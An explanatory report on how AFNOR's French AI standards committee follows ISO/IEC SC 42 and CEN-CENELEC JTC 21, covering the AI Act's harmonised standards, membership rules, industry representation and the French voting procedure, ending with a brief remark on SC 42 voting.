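# AFNOR's artificial intelligence committee: how France takes part in ISO/IEC SC 42 and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

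## What the French AI committee is and what it is for

The French AI committee decides France's position on technical standards for artificial intelligence. AFNOR, the French national standards body, runs it under the name *commission de normalisation* on artificial intelligence, or CN IA. Its members are companies, public bodies and other organisations with an interest in the subject. A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

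Most of the drafting happens outside France, in two bodies that the committee follows. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes AI standards for the whole world, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21) writes them for Europe. The French members read the drafts from both, agree on comments, decide how France will vote and nominate experts to help with the writing. The European work carries more legal weight. In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which sets broad requirements for risky AI systems. The EU is relying on JTC 21 to turn those requirements into specifications that an engineer can check.

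### Why France needs a mirror committee

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) jointly run SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, jointly run JTC 21. All four organisations have national members, and only those members vote, so companies, trade unions and consumer associations have no vote. AFNOR, which dates from 1926, is the French member of ISO (Richy, 2026). CEN-CENELEC directs anyone who wants to see JTC 21 documents or attend its meetings to the standards body or national committee of their own country. International associations can set up a liaison with JTC 21 directly, which gives them access to the work but no vote.

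France has one vote in each committee, and many French organisations want a say in how AFNOR casts it. A mirror committee hears these organisations, finds a position they can accept and passes it on. AFNOR has other mirror committees besides the one on AI. France's national strategy, the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026), mentions one on digital product passports, which AFNOR created in late 2023 so that French organisations could follow the European committee on that subject.

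SC 42 is the subcommittee for AI and big data within JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, which has produced more than 3,500 standards under an American secretariat. SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI inside an organisation. Fauroux (2025) explained how it works in *IA*, a presentation from AFNOR's regional office in Marseille. The organisation defines its role (supplier, producer, user) and its objectives, then assesses the risks AI poses to it and AI's effects on individuals and society. It must then go through a list of controls and justify including or leaving out each one.

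CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, which is younger than SC 42, on 1 June 2021. It brings together over 300 experts from more than 20 countries. Its five working groups cover strategic advice, operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity. It can write a European standard from scratch or adopt an international one.

AFNOR must adopt every European standard, including those from JTC 21, unchanged as a French standard, and withdraw any French standard that conflicts with it, even if France voted against it. AFNOR may also adopt international standards, including those from SC 42, but it doesn't have to.

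The distinction is not strict, because JTC 21 can take over texts from SC 42, and the European rule then requires AFNOR to adopt them. Many standards in the French catalogue have the prefix "NF EN ISO", which marks this route from world level through Europe to France. A clause that the French members do not object to in SC 42 may later become part of a French standard, which is a good practical reason for one committee to follow both SC 42 and JTC 21.

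### Why the work matters legally

The AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. For example, it requires providers of these systems to manage risks but does not specify how. Standards are meant to provide the method, and EU law gives some of them a special status.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations. Their technical committees draft the standards, and the national members vote on them. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if the review is positive, adopts a decision publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described its role in a reply that appears among the European Ombudsman's documents. A European standard that answers such a request is called a harmonised standard. Once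 its reference is published in the Official Journal, it gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider who doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but has to show this by other means.

For the AI Act the Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report on a joint project between AFNOR and Hub France IA, an association of French AI organisations, lists the ten subjects of the request:

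1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping, through logging built into the system
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management for providers
10. conformity assessment, meaning the procedure for checking a system against the requirements

Hub France IA concluded from this that whoever helps to write harmonised standards helps to define what the law will require in practice. This is a fair reason for companies to send people to AFNOR, though the project existed to recruit participants and the claim is a little too strong. The Commission can decline to cite a standard it finds inadequate, and the AI Act also allows it to adopt "common specifications" in place of standards. But most providers will prefer a ready-made way to comply over arguing with a regulator, so the drafters have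 real influence over how the Act works.

That influence has attracted scrutiny. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

JTC 21's current work for the Commission also leaves out a large part of the AI Act, the chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for these models. The Commission points providers to a Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

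### The timetable in late 2026

The standards are late. The Commission first asked for them by April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

By late 2026 they had finished one, EN 18286, which sets out how a provider of AI systems should run a quality management system. It corresponds to Article 17 of the AI Act and to the ninth subject on the list above. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The standard had no legal effect until 14 October, after the Commission had cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Plans for any later standard will need to allow for a similar gap of about eleven weeks.

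The other nine subjects had no cited standard in October 2026. For logging, for example, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists a July 2026 text of the first part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". The text still has the prefix "pr", which marks a European draft.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules, days before they were due to apply. In the opening recitals, Parliament and the Council said they did this mainly because the standards were late and so were the national authorities that were to supervise the Act.

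| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These calendar dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, although under the recitals the Commission should have support for providers in place in time. If JTC 21 is late again, the obligations for Annex III systems will still start in December 2027, and providers will have to meet some of them without a presumption of conformity. The French members will have a busy 2027, because most of the remaining texts still have to go through comment, vote and citation.

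The same regulation widened the reach of JTC 21's work in one respect. It removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machines. Until that law has its own AI standards, machine builders may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. This matters in France, where the national strategy had already criticised the lack of a harmonised standard for judging the performance of machine-learning safety systems in machines.

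### Where the committee sits in the French system

The French AI committee has several layers above it. The top layer in the *Règles pour la normalisation française* (2017), the rulebook for the French system, is the Comité de coordination et de pilotage de la normalisation (CCPN), AFNOR's coordination and steering committee. Acting on delegation from AFNOR's board, the CCPN prepares the national strategy, sets priorities, approves the rulebook and arbitrates disputes among its own members.

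The strategic committees sit below the CCPN, which decides what each one covers and appoints its chair. They try to anticipate developments in broad areas and propose directions. Below the strategic committees are the standards committees, including the French AI committee. The standards committees work on the texts of the standards and can have expert groups under them for particular tasks.

A standards bureau runs each standards committee and supplies its secretary. Some bureaux belong to a single industry, such as railways or aerospace. AFNOR coordinates the whole system and also runs committees as a bureau itself. To keep these two jobs separate, the rules for bureaux apply to AFNOR whenever it does a bureau's work.

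The CCPN's influence on AI is easiest to see in the national strategy, which its members drew up. In the foreword, Sébastien Martin, the minister delegate for industry, argued that whoever writes standards shapes markets. The chapter on AI commits France to an active part in both SC 42 and JTC 21. It calls for standards with suitable requirements on transparency, risk management and fundamental rights. France also wants to bring European ethical principles into the international texts and to lead on adding sustainability goals, and it hopes that all this will make French AI products more competitive. The strategy does not rank these aims, so the committee must settle conflicts between them draft by draft, such as when a requirement that protects rights may well be expensive for a French supplier.

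### From the first years to the roadmap

The committee's founding date and the name of its present chair are both uncertain. Patrick Bezombes was chair by 2019. On 30 March 2021 ActuIA, a news site on artificial intelligence, reported that AFNOR was presenting a paper on "digital territoriality" by its AI and cybersecurity committees. The French AI committee is therefore older than JTC 21, so of the two committees it now follows, it could at first have followed only SC 42.

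Public funding began in 2021 through a *Grand Défi* (grand challenge), one of a series of state programmes for breakthrough innovation. The one on AI aimed to make AI systems secure, reliable and fit for certification. The General Secretariat for Investment, a French government office, oversaw it. A consortium called Confiance.ai worked on tools and methods for trustworthy AI, and AFNOR took charge of standards, with the task of defining a national strategy, increasing French influence over the standards that mattered to France, and involving smaller companies, start-ups and researchers.

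The main result was a roadmap with six lines of work, which Fauroux summarised:

- standards on trust, covering security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness, each with a definition, technical requirements and ways to measure it
- standards on the governance and management of AI, with an approach based on risk
- standards on supervision and reporting, including a person's ability to take back control at critical moments
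- standards on the competence of certification bodies
- standards for certain digital tools, such as simulations that use synthetic data
- easier access to standards and easier use of them

This roadmap was probably published in early 2022. Hub France IA dates it to March 2021, probably a slip for March 2022. The 2021 date cannot be right because, according to Fauroux, the state gave AFNOR its mandate only in May 2021, and AFNOR built the programme on a consultation that summer in which 260 French organisations and specialists took part. ActuIA carried an item on the Grand Défi on 25 April 2022, which also fits publication in early 2022.

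The roadmap came about a year before the Commission's request and overlaps heavily with its ten subjects. Robustness, transparency, risk management and human oversight appear in both. Both lists could follow from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, before AFNOR had its mandate, so the overlap is not proof of French influence. The roadmap does show that AFNOR anticipated the request well. French experts went on to lead some of the European projects that followed, including one on the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

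AFNOR still had to find people to do the work, so in October 2022 it and Hub France IA began a 16-month project to interest French companies in AI standards. The project's nine online sessions up to April 2023 drew 251 attendances, though many people may have come more than once. According to the project's report, organisations that use AI had no knowledge of standards.

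## Who can join, who does, and what it costs

Under the *Règles pour la normalisation française*, every standards committee is open to all interested parties, so any organisation with an interest in AI, such as a company, union or university, can apply to join the French AI committee. Individuals can't join on their own account, only as representatives mandated by an organisation.

### The entry procedure

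As the committee's standards bureau, AFNOR must explain the terms of participation to applicants, including any fee. The applicant names the organisation they represent in a declaration of interests and chooses an interest category for it. AFNOR records both and gives the new member a handbook of their duties. If a member neglects those duties, AFNOR can reconsider their registration.

Members receive the drafts under discussion, the meeting reports, and help with procedure and drafting. AFNOR must also ensure they have access to training, which newcomers will probably need.

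A few people take part without being members in this sense, including the ministries' standards officers, AFNOR's own coordinators and contacts from related committees. They provide information but do not defend any interest or take part in decisions.

These rules come from the tenth edition, dated October 2017. AFNOR may have changed details since then, so applicants should ask for the current text.

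### Interest categories

An organisation's category depends on its relation to the committee's subject. In the *Règles*, a car maker is a "manufacturer" on the committee for road vehicles but a "user" on the committee for screws and bolts, because it buys them. Four categories are positions in the supply chain: supplier, manufacturer or service provider, intermediary, and user or recipient. The other five are regulatory authority, public policy body, final beneficiary, technical support and evaluator.

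None of the examples in the rules concerns AI, so placing AI organisations takes some interpretation:

| Organisation | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Manufacturer or service provider | It makes the product. If it only sells models to firms that build systems from them, "supplier" may fit better. |
| Company deploying AI | User or recipient | It uses a system that someone else made. |
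| Test laboratory | Evaluator | It assesses the product. |
| Ministry | Regulatory authority, public policy body or user | It may regulate AI, promote it or buy it. |
| Trade union | Final beneficiary | It speaks for workers whom AI systems affect. |
| Consumer group | Final beneficiary, or user | It speaks for people who buy or are subject to AI. |

"User" here means a user of the product. A developer that applies a standard on risk management is still a manufacturer.

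Management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, are an exception. For these, a single category for companies that implement the system replaces the supply-chain categories, so it would include both developers and deployers. The French AI committee handles both management and product standards, and the rules allow a bureau to classify members separately for different parts of the work. That seems sensible for AI, because developers and deployers may want different things from a standard on transparency but much the same from one on internal management.

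Members declare their own category, and everyone on the committee can see it. Signing the attendance sheet counts as a declaration of interest. AFNOR must check that the category fits the member's declaration, especially when someone represents an organisation other than their own. Beyond that, the system relies on members to notice mistakes, on the grounds that they know the field.

The check on members' interests is weakest for consultants. The rules don't require a bureau to examine a consultant's interests more closely than any other member's. A consultant whose main client is a large AI developer could therefore sit on the committee as the representative of a small advisory firm, and the other members might not know about the client.

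AFNOR must also make its best efforts to find organisations from each relevant category and balance the committee, with particular attention to small firms. Because AFNOR only has to try, a committee can be unbalanced even if AFNOR has followed the rules.

### Fees and special status

The rules don't set a fee; each bureau specifies what its members must contribute, so an applicant must ask AFNOR for the amount. That amount could change in the next few years. Sales of standards also fund part of French standardisation, and the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* describes a change in this economic model as inevitable.

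Article 14 of decree 2009-697, the main French decree on standardisation, gives a special status to certain participants:

- consumer associations, and approved environmental associations, that are representative at national level
- representative trade unions
- firms with fewer than 250 employees that do not depend for more than 25% on a group with more than 250
- public educational establishments and public scientific and technological establishments
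- ministries, for the participation of their standards officer and that person's deputy

The *Règles* reproduce this list but omit the benefit attached to it. The benefit is probably an exemption from the fee, since the test for small firms seems to measure ability to pay. Applicants counting on an exemption should check the current decree and ask AFNOR for written confirmation.

Four examples show how the status works. A large company that builds AI systems joins as a manufacturer or service provider. It is not on the list, so it pays what AFNOR charges, though it may recover some of its costs through the research tax credit. The industry minister named this credit in the *Stratégie* as one way the state supports investment in standards work.

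Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, is a public scientific and technological establishment, so it is on the list. Its researchers need a mandate from Inria and would probably count as technical support, or as evaluators if they test systems.

An independent start-up with 40 employees is also on the list. If it builds AI systems, it belongs to the same interest category as the large company.

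Suppose a group with over 250 staff then invests in the start-up, which comes to depend on it for more than 25%. The start-up still has 40 employees, the same interest category and the same right to join, but it is no longer on the list. If the status does bring an exemption, the start-up would now pay like the large company. It would also lose the status in every French committee, because the status belongs to the organisation and, unlike the interest category, does not vary with the subject. The passage quoted in the rules does not define "depend". Shareholding is the obvious measure, but a start-up with a large corporate investor should ask how dependence is measured.

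The fee may be the smaller part of the cost. *Bias baked in* (2025), a study of JTC 21 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Bezombes (2019), a retired general working as an AI consultant who then chaired the French AI committee, credited his involvement in AI standards to the EU-funded project StandICT: "Without StandICT, I simply wouldn't have done it." If the chair needed outside money, a small association without a specialist on its staff will probably find it even harder to take part.

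### The effort to recruit newcomers

AFNOR and Hub France IA tried to widen participation through their joint project, which was supported by France Digitale, an association of start-ups. Before the project began, they held two introductory sessions, on 28 June and 12 July 2022, which drew 73 and 39 people. The project's nine sessions had 251 attendances, an average of 28 per session, ranging from 10 at a session on risk in banking to 46 at the launch meeting. Hub France IA did not report how many attendees later joined the committee.

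Suppliers of AI systems at the sessions expected to have to rely on standards to comply with the AI Act, and they worried that small firms would struggle to afford to buy the documents and put them into practice. A free seat on the committee would not address this concern, which was about the cost of using standards.

A court ruling may help with the purchase price. In March 2024, in the *Public.Resource.Org* case, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts that a standard becomes part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The reference for EN 18286 has been published, so a small supplier should be able to request the text from the Commission. The ruling does not cover drafts or international standards that the Commission has not cited, such as ISO/IEC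 42001.

Readability was the other main complaint. Small firms had trouble working out which standards applied to them and understanding those standards well enough to use them in designing or managing a system. Participants also wanted general AI standards to fit with those for particular industries, without overlaps or gaps.

Hub France IA attributed the users' lack of knowledge partly to their position at the end of the value chain, where it saw no need to train them in standards for designing systems. That conclusion is questionable because users have their own interest category and are well placed to say what information they need from a supplier. Hub France IA also found that start-ups and smaller companies had not set aside the resources to follow regulation and standards continuously, which it put down to cost. *Que peut-on attendre de la normalisation en matière d'intelligence artificielle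 ?* (2022), a document from a French industry event, calls on end users to organise themselves so that they can take part, but acknowledges that most would find this difficult.

AFNOR is still recruiting start-ups and cybersecurity specialists. In a brochure, it invites them to join a standards committee, offering them the chance to influence future standards in France, in Europe and worldwide.

### Who sits on the committee

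AFNOR must keep a list of members by name and interest category. Corporate Europe Observatory says AFNOR is one of the few national bodies that publish who takes part in their AI committee, and it tallied the French members itself. The table compares that tally with the group's figures for two other national committees and for JTC 21.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
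|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | Over half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI), 89 members | Over half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 people | Not given | Not given |
| JTC 21, sample of 143 people | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |

The French industry members included several people each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM.

The study gives no total for France, so the 4% can't be turned into a number of people. The tally is good evidence that companies outnumber everyone else on the French committee, but it can't show whether developers outnumber deployers, because "industry" combines companies that sell AI with companies that buy it. A count by AFNOR's own interest categories would show this.

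The membership list is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer active in an unnamed country's AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. If the French committee is similar, the balance among its few active members matters more than the balance across its whole membership.

### Does industry dominate?

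The evidence for JTC 21 as a whole is weaker than the evidence for France. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people involved in JTC 21, mainly by searching LinkedIn for those who said they were. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. The sample was incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at over 200 at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think the sample was biased, but LinkedIn may well over-represent consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise such work.

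According to the study, the European Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry was in the majority. But its later reply to the Ombudsman cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Both counts could be roughly right if some of the "independents" are consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or how the organisers sorted them.

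The same platform lists JTC 21's members but shows only which national body appointed each one, so a French expert appears under AFNOR, not their employer. AFNOR's own list may be the only official public record of who employs the French participants.

The study also complains about confidentiality, though it overstates the problem a little. It quotes the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation, but the full sentence, which the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, applies when someone uses information from outside the official minutes without consent. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had cited the code as a safeguard for transparency. That description is also too favourable, because participants were unsure what they could discuss. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that they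 could not even talk about who was on the committee.

Large companies have another advantage that doesn't show up in a headcount for one country. A multinational can help shape several national positions by joining the national body of every country where it has a branch, whereas a 40-person French start-up can join only AFNOR.

Legal scholars worry about what this means for fundamental rights. Standards for toys or medical devices mostly deal with physical safety, but the AI Act's standards also bear on questions such as how much bias in a hiring system is acceptable. According to the article *Standardised bias?*, standards bodies must either settle such questions themselves, for which they arguably lack legitimacy, or seek agreement among groups whose interests may be too far apart. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, fear that well-resourced companies will weaken the protection of people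 affected by AI. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they propose that the Commission take charge of politically contested subjects and issue common specifications instead.

The European Commission defends industry's role because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how AI systems work, and because companies are the main users of those specifications. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who provides AI systems. These are good reasons to have many companies on a committee, but they justify a civil society share of 4% less well, since a committee can add union or consumer representatives without losing any engineers.

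Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, provides for European organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. All four follow JTC 21, and EU grants pay for much of their standards work in all fields. The European Commission put the average yearly grants at €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers. The small firms' organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness, set up in January 2023. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the around 200 registered participants at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 included three of the four organisations and several non-profits.

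These organisations still have no vote, and they face difficulties besides money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, consulted experts for its analysis, and most of them saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time it takes and the complexity of the process.

The national committee gives a French union or consumer association a say in how France votes and access to SC 42, neither of which the European route offers. The four European organisations have no automatic right to take part in SC 42. However, the EU grants go to those organisations, so a French association would have to find the staff time itself, even if article 14 exempts it from the fee.

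The European rules may soon change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace 1025/2012, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). While that proposal was pending, the European Ombudsman called for more transparency in November 2026, following a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The group had asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. Requiring consultants to name their clients would close the gap that the French rules leave for them.

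## How a French position is agreed and a vote cast

Suppose JTC 21 finishes a draft standard on logging, one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, and its chair judges that the members broadly agree on the text. The CEN-CENELEC management centre then sends the draft to the national members for Enquiry. France has to reply with one vote and one table of comments.

The French AI committee should already know the draft, because the *Règles pour la normalisation française Partie 1* recommend that the secretary circulate an early version to members. They also require the committee to give each European project a priority level. At level I, enough French organisations participate actively to defend French interests. At level II they only monitor the work, and at level III they stay out, except perhaps to answer the public enquiry. If a low-priority draft draws no French response, France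 abstains and explains that it lacks the expertise. The AI Act standards are presumably at level I, but the committee sets the level project by project.

### The French public enquiry

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the Enquiry lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for an extension before it starts. AFNOR runs a French public enquiry during that period. It puts the draft on its website free of charge, with a French version, and alerts the committee's members and other organisations that have shown an interest. Anyone who gives a name and an email address can comment. For European drafts, the French enquiry usually lasts six weeks and must last at least two.

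The timetable is tight. The *Règles* allow AFNOR five working days to ask the standards bureau for the information it needs, the bureau ten to reply and AFNOR another eight to open the enquiry. If both take all the time allowed, a six-week enquiry closes in the eleventh week and leaves seven working days to sort the comments, meet and vote. The bureau must also give ten working days' notice of the meeting, unless it announced the date when the enquiry opened. AFNOR is its own bureau for AI, so the first steps should go faster, but a secretary would still do well to fix the meeting date at the start.

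When the enquiry closes, the secretary puts the comments into an anonymous table and invites the members, and any outsiders who commented, to a meeting. They accept each comment, reject it with a reason, or note it with an explanation. An outsider's comment must get the same treatment as a member's. If the comments are mostly editorial or nobody disputes them, the secretary can propose replies in writing instead.

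The same enlarged group then settles the French position and the comments France will send. Organisations that haven't joined the committee can therefore take part. For example, a start-up can answer the enquiry on logging and help decide France's position on that draft. But the enquiry comes late, when the working group has already settled most of the text.

### What counts as consensus

The French rules take their definition of consensus from an ISO/IEC guide. Consensus means general agreement, with no firm opposition on substance from any important part of the interests involved, reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile differences. It does not have to be unanimous.

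The definition of consensus sets no percentage. Even if thirty companies favour a draft, there is no consensus if an important interest firmly opposes it, although a single stubborn member cannot prevent consensus. Companies far outnumber civil society groups on the French AI committee, so consensus can depend on whether a trade union or consumer association counts as an "important" interest. The rules do not define the word, and the chair presumably decides. The secretary must help the chair hear all parties and reach consensus.

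Outside the public enquiry, the committee reaches its positions through a "formal consultation" of all members. This can take place at a meeting, if the decision is on the agenda, or by correspondence, usually over a period of one month. Members who can't attend the meeting can send their views beforehand.

### Approve, disapprove or abstain

A country has three choices at both the Enquiry and the Formal Vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, guidance from 2017, explains when to use each.

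| Situation in France | Vote at Enquiry |
|---|---|
| The draft is acceptable even if JTC 21 rejects every technical change that France requests | Approve |
| The draft is acceptable only with changes | Disapprove, with a full justification |
| The members cannot agree, or France has no expertise or interest | Abstain |

The first row is strict because the Enquiry may be the only vote. If the result is positive and JTC 21 accepts no technical changes, it can skip the Formal Vote and publish. The measures CEN and CENELEC took in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards make this more likely.

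The French rules suggest a tactic that fits badly with this guidance. France may approve a draft it finds unacceptable, while warning that it will vote against the text later if its comments have no effect. But JTC 21 may skip the Formal Vote if it rejects all the comments, and France would then have no chance to vote against the text. Even if there is a Formal Vote, CEN expects a country that approved at Enquiry to approve again, unless the draft has changed substantially or the consultant who assesses harmonised standards has given a negative opinion. If France can't accept a draft, a justified "no" at Enquiry is safer.

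A deadlock on the committee is worse for France than a vote either way, because France should then abstain, and CEN and CENELEC don't count abstentions. This would happen if the developers wanted to approve the logging draft while unions and consumer associations firmly opposed it because it lets companies delete logs too soon. There would be no consensus to approve or disapprove. Opponents can therefore stop France from voting for a draft, but they can't make it vote against.

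A country that abstained at Enquiry should vote against the final text only if other countries' comments have substantially changed it. If a country's vote goes against expectations like this and causes a draft to fail, the European committee's secretary asks the country to reconsider. If the country refuses, the matter goes to CEN's Technical Board, the body above the technical committees.

### The Formal Vote and the government's objection

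If JTC 21 does hold a Formal Vote, France can no longer improve the text, because CEN keeps any technical comments for the next revision. The time allowed is uncertain. The January 2026 regulations give eight weeks, but CEN's procedure page *Formal Vote*, dated 7 October 2026, gives four, so the committee should plan for four.

Consulting the members by correspondence would take up the whole of a four-week vote. The *Règles* allow the bureau to consult only the committee's chair instead, and a shorter vote gives it more reason to do so. A member who cares about the final text may want to ask the secretary in advance how the committee will decide.

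The government also has a say at this stage. AFNOR consults the interministerial delegate for standards, an official who has one month to object. The grounds include conflict with the law, conflict with French standards policy and the lack of a French version. If the objection still stands when the vote closes, France must vote against the standard, even if the committee had agreed to approve it. However, AFNOR starts this consultation during the vote only if the delegate would have at least a month, which a four-week vote does not allow. Unless AFNOR has changed its 2017 rules, the delegate would be consulted only after France had voted. <br>

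### Who submits the vote

The standards bureau submits France's vote and informs AFNOR, as coordinator, at the same time. For the French AI committee, AFNOR is also the standards bureau, and the committee's secretary must make sure the vote is submitted on time.

JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, but France votes only once. Each country sends a single delegation to a joint committee, and each project has either CEN or CENELEC as its lead organisation. The lead organisation runs the Enquiry and the vote under its own rules, which matters because CEN and CENELEC count votes differently. JTC 21's work programme names the lead for each project, and JTC 21 can change the lead by simple majority.

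A draft may also concern several French committees. AFNOR's cybersecurity committee, for example, might want a say in a JTC 21 standard on protecting AI systems from attack. The French rules attach each draft to one committee, and only that committee's bureau sends the French position. Another committee can appoint a liaison, normally its secretary, who points out technical inconsistencies with that committee's standards but does not represent an interest.

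For other matters, such as choosing delegates or voting on a new chair, the committees that follow the same European body jointly choose one of their number or a coordination group as the "central point". The central point gathers their views and produces a single French answer. If the committees disagree, they can ask AFNOR to arbitrate.

### Complaints and appeals

A member, or anyone who answered the public enquiry, can complain in writing to the bureau if they think the secretary recorded a consensus that did not exist. They can also complain about a decision, the minutes or a position that French delegates took at a European meeting. The bureau must acknowledge the complaint within a week and reply within two months.

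If the reply is unsatisfactory, the complainant has three months to appeal to the strategic committee above the French AI committee. They must show either that the AI committee broke the rules and harmed them, or that its position works against a wider interest such as innovation, safety or the environment. The strategic committee's chair and secretary look for a solution everyone can accept, if necessary at a conciliation meeting, and the strategic committee then makes a final decision.

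This procedure is too slow to change the outcome of a vote. It takes five months (two for the bureau's reply, two for the search for a solution and one for the decision), while the Enquiry lasts 12 weeks. A member can appeal earlier if waiting for the bureau's reply would make the appeal pointless, but work on the draft continues in the meantime. A member probably gains more by having an objection recorded in the minutes before the vote than by appealing afterwards.

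People not involved in the work can also protest about access, consultation or a published standard, and must get a reply within two months. The CCPN, the body at the top of the French system, arbitrates only disputes between AFNOR, the other standards bureaux and the interministerial delegate.

### How Europe counts the votes

A European standard has to pass two tests, one based on the number of countries and one on their size. The January 2026 regulations set these thresholds:

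| Lead organisation | Countries in favour | Weight in favour |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | At least 55% of those voting | At least 65% of the population of the countries voting |
| CENELEC | A simple majority of those voting | At least 71% of the weighted votes cast |

CEN and CENELEC weight France's vote differently. In the 2023 edition of CEN-CENELEC's *Règlement intérieur Partie 2*, France has 29 weighted votes in CENELEC, the joint highest number. In CEN, its weight is its population, 67.5 million in 2021, or 10.84% of the total for all 34 members. Older figures still circulate, so anyone calculating a real result should use the tables in the 2026 edition.

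For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members only. In the 2023 tables, the Blue-type members are the 29 from the European Economic Area, so the second count excludes the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. France's share of the population rises to 14.9% in that count. CEN's *Voting policy* (2024) explains that the double count implements an EU regulation of 2022.

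If both counts are positive, the standard passes. It also passes if only the Blue-type count is positive, but the other members then have to adopt it only if they voted for it. If only the count of all members is positive, the result is "pending". JTC 21 then has two weeks to discuss it before it goes to the technical boards. If the boards can't agree, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. If both counts are negative, the draft fails.

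Two hypothetical votes on the logging draft show how much France's vote can affect the result. In both, CEN leads the project and every country except France votes. In the first, Germany and Italy oppose the draft and the other 31 countries support it. In the second, Germany and Austria oppose it. The percentages are shares of population, based on 2023 figures.

| Opponents | France | In favour, all members | In favour, Blue-type | Result |
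|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Italy | Approves | 77.2% | 68.6% | Adopted |
| Germany and Italy | Abstains | 74.4% | 63.1% | Pending |
| Germany and Austria | Disapproves | 74.4% | 64.8% | Pending |
| Germany and Austria | Abstains | 83.4% | 76.1% | Adopted |

The population test decides the result here, since almost 90% or more of the countries are in favour every time, enough to pass the test on the number of countries. In the first vote, the Blue-type countries have 452.7 million people, of whom 142.2 million live in the two opposing countries. That leaves 310.5 million in favour, or 68.6%. If France abstains, its population is removed from both the supporters and the total, leaving 243.0 million out of 385.2 million, or 63.1%, just below the threshold.

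An abstention can therefore affect the result. In the first vote, a deadlock among the French members holds up a standard that could have passed with France's support. In the second, it lets a standard through when a French vote against could have stopped it, at least for a time. To work out which side a deadlock would help, French members need to know how the other large countries are likely to vote.

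If CENELEC led the project, the draft would pass in all four cases, with at least 79% of the weighted votes in both counts. CENELEC's scale favours smaller countries and gives France only 8.7% of the Blue-type weight. France's vote therefore carries more weight on projects that CEN leads.

France can't block a standard alone under either system, so it needs allies. It should look for them before the vote opens, because during the vote members can't formally discuss the draft at official meetings or circulate their positions through the official online tools.

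### Voting in SC 42

Each participating country in SC 42 has one vote, whatever its size, so France has to rely more on persuasion.

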